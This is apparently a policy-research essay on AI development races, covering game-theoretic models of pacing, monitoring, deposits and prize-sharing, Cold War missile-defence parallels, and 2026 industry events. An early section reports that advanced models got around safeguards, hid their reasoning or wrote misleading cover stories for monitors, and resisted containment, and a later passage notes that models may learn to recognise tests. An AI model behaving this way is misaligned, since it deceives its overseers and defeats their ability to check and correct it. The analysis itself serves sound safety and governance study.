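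In this case the tests found a problem, and the company gave up a planned product because of it. That is strong evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always overrides bad news. We can learn less from it about problems the tests missed. The setback was also limited, since OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for the next version on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. A developer might find it much harder to shelve a model if the problem would take a year to fix.

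By November, doubts extended well beyond one model. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. They also said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

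Mills's sources gave two reasons why safety had become harder to judge. First, training with rewards makes systems better at cheating, including getting around safeguards. Second, researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning before it acted, but the most advanced models sometimes hid it or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, tests could become less informative as the systems became more dangerous.

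Most of these people spoke anonymously, and worried employees may be more willing to talk to reporters. But the companies' public statements were consistent with their accounts. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly. In September Anthropic's head of alignment had written that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", weeks after the company defended its safeguards. The two statements are compatible, since one concerned existing safeguards and the other the speed of the whole field, but they show how quickly a developer's public tone can change.

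The events of 2026 therefore fit poorly with the idea that partial success leads to overconfidence and then to racing. As models became more capable, developers saw more evidence of misbehavior, and at least some of them acted on it. But the doubts Mills described were strongest among employees, some of whom feared that executives would choose profits over safety. In the five-developer example, the estimate that matters is the one held by whoever can decide to go ahead.

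Companies could also slow releases without slowing development. One option under discussion was to keep the strongest models internal and sell only products based on them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". A company that lost confidence in releasing its systems could still use them to build better ones, and outsiders would mainly see the pause in releases.

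### How a rival interprets a breakthrough

A rival usually has to judge a developer's alignment work by what the developer says about it. On the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI called the model the most intelligent and best-aligned in the world. The model's safety report contained many more qualifications, and within days OpenAI added a warning that its tests did not establish reliability. A foreign government that read both the claim and the warning might still wonder which one OpenAI's leaders believed.

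A leading developer that thinks its system is safe will probably deploy it sooner, whether or not it is right, which leaves rivals less time to interfere. A rival may therefore want to act before it can tell whether the alignment breakthrough is real. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposed standoff in which powers sabotage each other's AI projects, a claimed breakthrough could bring an attack forward.

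Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a rival loses 100 points if control of the AI is lost and 80 if the leader dominates. The leader is holding back because of a 40 percent risk of losing control, and will go ahead only if it believes the risk has fallen to 15 percent. Suppose also that sabotage would stop the project completely, but the rival would lose 30 points through retaliation or a wider conflict.

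If the leader announces a breakthrough and the rival believes it, the rival expects to lose 83 points if the leader goes ahead. Sabotage is then the better choice if the rival thinks the leader is more than 36 percent likely to go ahead. If the rival thinks the leader is sincere but mistaken, it expects to lose 88 points, because the true risk is still 40 percent, and the threshold for sabotage falls to 34 percent.

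The rival's skepticism matters much more if it fears domination less. If it loses only 20 points by being dominated, a real breakthrough would justify sabotage only when the leader was at least 94 percent likely to go ahead. If the breakthrough were false but the leader believed in it, that threshold would fall to 58 percent. Doubting the claim can therefore make sabotage more attractive to the rival, unless it concludes that the leader doesn't believe the claim either.

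A rival could respond to the leader's announcement by speeding up its own program. It might fear that the leader was about to get far ahead, or conclude that alignment was easier than it had thought. If that conclusion were mistaken, one developer's overconfidence would have spread to another. A rival could also respond to good news by relaxing, especially if the leader shared the method and the rival could check that it worked.

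Secrecy makes a claimed breakthrough more disruptive. Fudenberg and Koh analyze firms that can hide a new system for a fixed time before deploying it, which lets a firm race unnoticed and build a lead. When the hazard is too low to make a firm pace whatever its rival does, firms can keep pacing only if this delay is short enough. With the earlier invented numbers, the longest delay at which they can keep pacing is about 0.20 time units if they think the hazard is 0.8, but only about 0.05 if they think it is 0.6.

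At both of those hazards, firms could keep pacing if they could see each other's work immediately. A modest increase in confidence would not end their restraint then, but it could if each firm were hiding its newest systems. In the model, hidden systems also pose no danger until a firm deploys them. If Anthropic's spokesperson is right that internal systems can be dangerous too, secrecy hides some of the risk as well as some of a firm's lead.

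There is little direct evidence of how governments react to alignment claims. The nearest AI case is the exchange in August 2026, when OpenAI paused despite Anthropic's confidence, but both companies were American and neither was considering sabotage. Missile defense has a longer record. In the 1960s, American planners prepared for stronger Soviet missile defenses than their own intelligence agencies thought likely, which suggests that governments can respond strongly to a shield they have not seen work.

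### Exaggerated claims about missile defense

The best-known inflated claim about missile defense dates from the Gulf War. In February 1991 President George H. W. Bush visited the factory that built the American Patriot missile and announced that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Iraqi Scud missiles they had engaged. The Army later reduced its claimed success rates, eventually to about 70 percent in Saudi Arabia and 40 percent in Israel.

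Those figures were also hard to support. In 1992 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found the strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of engagements. For most of the rest, nobody had collected good enough data to tell. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied television footage and argued that Patriot might have destroyed very few warheads or none.

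The error was easy to make from the ground. Patriot interceptors exploded near their targets, and the Scuds often broke apart as they fell, so people saw flashes and debris whether or not the warhead survived. Similarly, a model that stops misbehaving in tests may have changed its aims, or it may have learned to recognize the tests. People who want the system to work can see either kind of evidence as success.

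The Patriot case shows how claims become inflated, but it is weaker evidence of how rivals respond to them, because Patriot protected small areas against short-range missiles and could not have stopped Soviet retaliation. Investigators could study the footage and craters afterward, but AI developers may have no equivalent record of a misaligned system that behaved well until it had the opportunity to misbehave.

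In the early 1980s the U.S. Defense Department planned to deceive the Soviet Union about a series of interceptor tests. It put explosives in the target that would go off if the interceptor passed close by without hitting it, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The General Accounting Office reported in 1994 that the interceptor had missed by too much in the early tests for the trick to work. Officials had dropped the plan before the first successful interception, in 1984.

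A government might spread such a claim to make a rival waste money or negotiate, but it can't control how the rival responds. Even if Soviet experts had realized a test was faked, Soviet leaders would still have had to consider whether the Americans authorized to launch an attack knew it was fake.

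## What makes waiting hold when alignment is only partly solved

A developer that would rather wait than race needs some assurance that its rivals are waiting too. Partial alignment makes that assurance harder to get, because it lowers the danger that gave everyone a reason to hold back. Better information about rivals, a smaller prize for finishing first, a rule that binds every developer, or an agreement to share safety methods might make up for some of the lost caution.

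### How long a developer can hide its progress

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms at a safety threshold, firms can keep to a safe speed *g* because each threatens to race forever if it sees the other cheat. If firms can hide their newest systems, that response comes late. A firm that secretly races for a time *L* while its rival stays at *g* builds a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The rival can never close it, because both firms develop at full speed once the rival finds out.

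In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.8, the longest delay at which firms could keep pacing was about 0.20 time units. In that time a cheater would gain a lead of 0.10 units of capability, enough to raise its profit about 10 percent above what it would earn in an even race. With a longer delay, the lead would be worth more to the cheater than the safety lost by cheating.

This limit applies only to moderate hazards. Below the model's lower cutoff, firms cannot keep pacing however quickly they see each other's work. Above the upper cutoff, secrecy does not matter, because a firm would keep to the safe speed even if its rival raced. If a method cut the hazard from 1.2 to 0.8, secrecy would therefore stop being harmless, and the two firms would have to watch each other closely. Faster safety progress has the opposite effect, because it lowers both cutoffs.

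Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), work inside each company and track its unreleased systems. That would make pacing possible in more cases but would not guarantee it, because in this version of the model, two firms that expect each other to race will both race, however short the delay.

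### Slow news and low trust

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a paper from two months earlier, models firms that can stop for good. In the model, only advancing the technology is dangerous, so once both firms stop, the danger ends and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. As the technology advances, the hazard eventually exceeds the extra profit growth a firm would get by advancing alone. A firm that stops at that point knows its rival will notice and want to stop too.

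Slow news can break this chain. If a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay, it may expect a disaster, or a large loss of market share, before the rival follows. Both firms may then race until disaster strikes. With constant growth rates and a constant hazard, they are certain to stop eventually only if news arrives faster than this rate:

minimum rate of news = *r*α/(λ − α + β)

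As in the pacing model, *r* is the discount rate, λ is the hazard, and α and β are the effects of a firm's own progress and its rival's progress on the firm's profit.

In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, the hazard is 1, so a race leads to disaster after one time unit on average. The minimum arrival rate of news is 1/15, so news can take up to 15 time units on average. If partial alignment cut the hazard to 0.6, the formula would give a limit of 7 time units. Both limits are very generous, so two firms that trust each other to be reasonable need little monitoring in this model. Each would still prefer to stop second, which can prolong the race somewhat.

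Low trust is a bigger problem. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm may be "crazy", meaning that it keeps going no matter what its rival does. A developer that was wrongly certain it could control its AI might behave the same way.

Reasonable firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news about whether a rival has stopped helps a firm that stops first, because a reasonable rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it easier to cheat on an agreed date by racing past it and stopping only after seeing proof that the rival has stopped. The cheater's own racing may cause a disaster before that proof arrives, so cheating is much less risky when news travels fast.

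Better monitoring can at first make the outcome worse in Fudenberg and Koh's example. Suppose each firm sees about an 8 percent chance that its rival is reasonable. If news takes more than about 2.3 time units to arrive on average, the two can stop together on an agreed date. Between 0.56 and 2.3 time units, they can no longer rely on an agreed date, but news is still too slow for either to stop first, so every equilibrium ends in disaster. Below 0.56 time units, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

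An 8 percent chance that the rival is reasonable is very low trust. With these numbers, faster news can do harm only if a firm puts that chance between about 7 and 12 percent. If trust is lower, the firms could not have stopped together anyway, and if it is higher, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the agreed date stops working.

But if the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the same formulas put this range at about 34 to 42 percent, a much more believable level of distrust between rival companies or governments. The minimum trust a firm needs to be willing to stop first, even with instant news, also rises from about 5 percent to 13 percent. Partial alignment makes racing less disastrous, so a firm has to be more confident in its rival before it gives up racing.

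Fudenberg and Koh also describe a variation with the opposite result. If existing systems remain dangerous after firms stop, a firm should stop when the danger added by the next step is large compared with the danger it already faces. Firms in severe danger then race for longer, because they have less to lose. A method that lowered the danger equally at every level of capability would give them more to lose, so they would stop sooner. The effect of such a method on when firms stop therefore depends largely on whether most of the danger comes from building new systems or from keeping existing ones.

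### When information makes a race more dangerous

An older model, from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), led to a more pessimistic view of information. In it, each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, its capability minus its safety, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding disaster.

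Suppose two teams each consider losing as bad as a disaster. If each knows the other's capability, the weaker team cuts its safety to zero to try to catch up, so the stronger team can choose only as much safety as its lead allows. A team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent risk of disaster.

If both capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the gap averages one-third and the average risk is 67 percent. If neither team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk is 50 percent. In this example, information about capabilities adds 17 percentage points of risk.

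That average combines two opposite effects. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found both in a later model of competing states, in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. States that learn about each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. In the example, two teams face a 20 percent risk if they discover a gap of 0.8 and a 90 percent risk if they discover a gap of 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage greatly increases the chance of winning.

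These results are compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's because players in the two models have different information and different ways to use it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn how strong their rivals are but choose their safety level only once, so they can't use the information to enforce an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms learn whether a rival is still holding back and can respond. Information is therefore most useful when players have an agreement to check, and most dangerous when they are in a close race without one.

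A company can't easily show that it is keeping to an agreed pace without also showing how far it has got, because a record of its progress reveals both. An evaluator inside the company could perhaps report only whether it was keeping to the pace.

Tan expects monitoring to have both effects, at different stages of a race. Early on, a leader can learn from monitoring that its rival is nowhere near deploying AGI, so it can do more safety work. Near the end, a trailing developer can learn that it is about to lose everything, and may then deploy an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with a smaller prize for the winner.

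### A common rule and the contest for first place

Gan's model of competing labs gives an idea of how much the prize matters. It covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan compares labs that race with labs that follow a common rule. Under the rule, every lab devotes the same share of its computing power to capability research, and that share is the one that is best for the labs as a group.

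| Arrangement | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs choose separately, with no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

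The unlimited rule nearly stops capability research. Labs still finish in under six years because their total computing power doubles every six months, and AI progress speeds up as models improve. A government might find a one-year delay easier to accept, but it would still leave a 47 percent chance of catastrophe.

Gan explains the difference by asking when a lab would accept one more month of delay. A racing lab accepts it only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, by about 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. Impatience for future profits accounts for 0.0025 of the racing lab's figure. Another 0.005 is there because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger it adds. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest, since a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the commercial prize.

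The contest's share of the extra risk depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. But if each lab first has to count all the danger it adds, the risk falls to 33 percent with the contest still in place, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The two shares average 65 percent.

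These percentages depend more on assumptions than they may seem to. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. He then set the strength of the contest so that labs in the model would behave this way. In the model, impatience and disregard for other labs' losses are not enough to explain such a fast race, and Gan attributes the rest of the speed to the contest. Other motives, such as a lab's belief that it is the safest, could explain it instead.

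When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk, the contest's average share falls to 44 percent, and the common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. A rule therefore lowers the risk less when the technology is safer to begin with, though 21 points is still a very large reduction.

If only one lab slows to the common rule's pace, its two rivals cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. If the prize were smaller than Gan assumes, the rivals would instead respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

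Still, an 18-point reduction would be remarkable for one company, and it contradicts Tan's assumption that a player who waits achieves nothing. But Gan thinks such a pledge would not last, because the lab would always gain by speeding up again.

### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan proposes changing developers' incentives by requiring them to place a large deposit with an independent custodian before deploying AGI. The deposit would impose a cost on the leading developer that its rival did not share, so the losses from a disaster would no longer cancel out of the leader's decision.

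In the earlier invented example, an aligned AGI is worth 100 points, costs 10 to deploy and carries a 40 percent risk of disaster. According to Tan's equation, a deposit of more than 125 points would remove the incentive to deploy first. If partial alignment cut the risk to 15 percent, the deposit would have to exceed 500 points, because the developer would be less likely to lose it.

Tan's written description is stricter than the equation. Under the description, a developer loses the deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows, while under the equation it loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be misaligned. If the loss were certain, a deposit of just over 50 points would be enough at a 40 percent risk, and just over 75 at 15 percent. The stricter version therefore requires a smaller deposit and depends less on how safe developers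 think they are. But it relies entirely on the certifier, whose tests may miss the same problems as the developers' own.

Tan calculates that a developer will be as cautious as is best for both players only if the deposit in the equation equals twice the cost of a disaster to each player. He acknowledges that no company or government could pay that much for a global catastrophe, so he sees smaller deposits as a partial deterrent. A developer might also willingly give up its deposit if it expected to dominate its rivals afterward.

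Sharing the prize would reduce that temptation. If the loser received half the value of AGI, finishing first would bring no advantage. Tan calculates the smallest share that would prevent players from deploying too early:

loser's share = (1 − π)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*)

Here π is again the chance that the AGI is aligned, *D* is each player's loss in a disaster and *I* is the cost of deployment. If *D* is 200 points, the loser has to receive 47 percent of the prize when the risk is 40 percent and 43 percent when it is 15 percent, so partial alignment hardly reduces what the winner has to give up.

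Companies might accept a milder version. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a proposal under which AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The paper adds this promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model, where it makes losing less bad relative to a disaster.

Suppose the two teams in the example above know each other's capabilities and promise to give away half of the prize. Each considers a donated point worth 60 percent of a point it keeps. The average risk of disaster then falls from 67 to 49 percent. Each team's expected payoff rises from 17 to 28 percent of the full prize, because it gains more from the lower risk than it loses by donating.

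Bova and colleagues found that firms have the most reason to join when the competition is most dangerous, so partial alignment could weaken that reason. A firm's promise may also be hard to enforce once it has won. They acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

### Sharing the safeguard

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan offered to share SDI technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not even share milking machines. Developers who publish an alignment method avoid this problem, because their rivals can read and test it.

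Even if Gorbachev had believed the American offer to share a leaky missile shield, sharing it might not have made a crisis safer. It would have removed the fear of a one-sided American advantage, but two equal, moderately effective shields can give both sides a reason to strike first. An enemy's shield also weakens a country's ability to retaliate. By contrast, giving a rival an alignment method makes everyone safer if the rival would have built the same AI system anyway.

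However, the method could also lead a rival to build a system it would otherwise have thought too dangerous. The earlier example shows both effects. Suppose again that each player loses 600 points in a disaster and that the method cuts the risk from 40 to 15 percent. A developer would rather deploy first if it thinks its rival is likely enough to deploy, and the table shows how likely that must be.

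| Who has the method | Owner or future owner of the method deploys if it puts the chance above | Rival deploys if it puts the chance above |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79% | 79% |
| Only the owner | 6% | Never deploys |
| Both | 17% | 17% |

If only the owner has the method, it has much to fear from its rival's more dangerous system, so it will deploy on even a slight suspicion that the rival is about to. Sharing the method makes the owner more patient, because losing to the rival would be less dangerous. But it also makes the rival willing to deploy on fairly weak suspicion, when it would never have deployed without the method.

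Sharing therefore removes one motive for racing and creates another. If the owner was going to deploy anyway, sharing does no harm in this example and would protect everyone if the rival later built a system of its own. But if both were holding back and trusted each other to keep doing so, sharing could end their restraint. The owner could reduce this danger by sharing the method only with rivals that agree to a common pace.

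Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, studied a similar bargain, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, in which the leader shares some of its technical discoveries if the trailing country agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology. The bargain can sometimes enforce itself, because each side would lose something by breaking it. When the rewards for being first are high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too large nor too small.

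Shared discoveries may also help a rival catch up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a trailing country that is not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Many alignment methods also make AI more useful. For example, training models on human ratings of their answers was partly alignment research, and it helped turn language models into popular products. Publishing such a method can therefore reduce both the risk and the leader's advantage.

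Publishing capability research could slow a race more than publishing safety research. In Gan's model, if all labs immediately publish every capability finding, none can get ahead, and they slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Each lab also takes into account all the danger it adds, because its findings advance everyone's systems. But a lab that published late or kept some work private would regain an advantage, and foreign rivals could use whatever labs published. Gan presents complete openness as an ideal case, and no leading company is close to it.

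### What companies and the White House tried in 2026

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so", he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Both men were describing firms that would pause if their competitors paused at the same time, but would not pause first.

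In February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if other labs did not. Gan's figures partly support this decision, since one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. But the decision also left rivals with one less promise to rely on, and in *Racing to Ruin* a firm's willingness to stop depends on how much it trusts the other firm.

In an open letter in July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI. Those tools would matter most at moderate levels of hazard, where firms can keep pacing only if they can see each other's work in time. Amodei published his own call for pacing in September, and several rival chief executives backed it. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established companies.

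The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, signed by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. As Gan describes it, each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also agreed to bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, includes no penalties and does not limit how fast companies develop AI.

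Gan expects that audits will not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much by speeding up. They could still make the race less dangerous. If audits led all three labs in the model to raise the share of computing power they devote to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. This reduction is slightly larger than one lab could achieve by slowing almost to a halt. It would be larger still if the labs did not also raise the share they devote to capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

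The accord does little to help companies trust each other, because it doesn't require them to publish the audit results. The outside auditors could eventually do the job Fudenberg and Koh have in mind for embedded evaluators, but only if they also tracked the speed of unreleased work and could tell rivals about it. Since no Chinese company signed, the accord gives American companies no assurance about competition from China.

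A limit on speed would also raise legal problems, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Gan notes that even the accord's planned regular meetings, where the companies will set safety standards, may raise antitrust concerns. He thinks regulators could treat standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but his model does not show that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

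By early December 2026, neither the open letter nor Amodei's proposal had led to a binding limit on the speed of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic had said they might slow down, but each kept that decision for itself. The companies that signed the accord wrote that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Such a law would make the audits compulsory but still let each company decide how fast to develop AI.
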